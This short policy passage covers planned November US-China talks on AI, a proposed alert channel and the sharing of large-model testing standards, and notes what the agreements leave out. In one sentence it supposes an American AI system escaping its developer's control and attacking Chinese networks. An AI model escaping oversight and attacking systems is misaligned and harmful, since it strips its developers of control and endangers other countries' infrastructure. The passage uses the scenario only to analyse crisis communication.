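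The United States and China scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for November. On 11 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States would discuss superintelligence with China around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. iFeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that he hoped to set up the warning channel and exchange standards for testing large models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

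A working channel could prevent some misunderstandings. If an American AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked Chinese networks, a quick warning might persuade China that the attack was not deliberate. But China might doubt the warning, because a government that had ordered the attack would send the same one. The announced agreements do not limit the pace of AI development, let either side inspect the other's computing power, or commit the leading country to restraint. Exchanging testing standards could be a first step towards verification if the two governments later let each other check the results.
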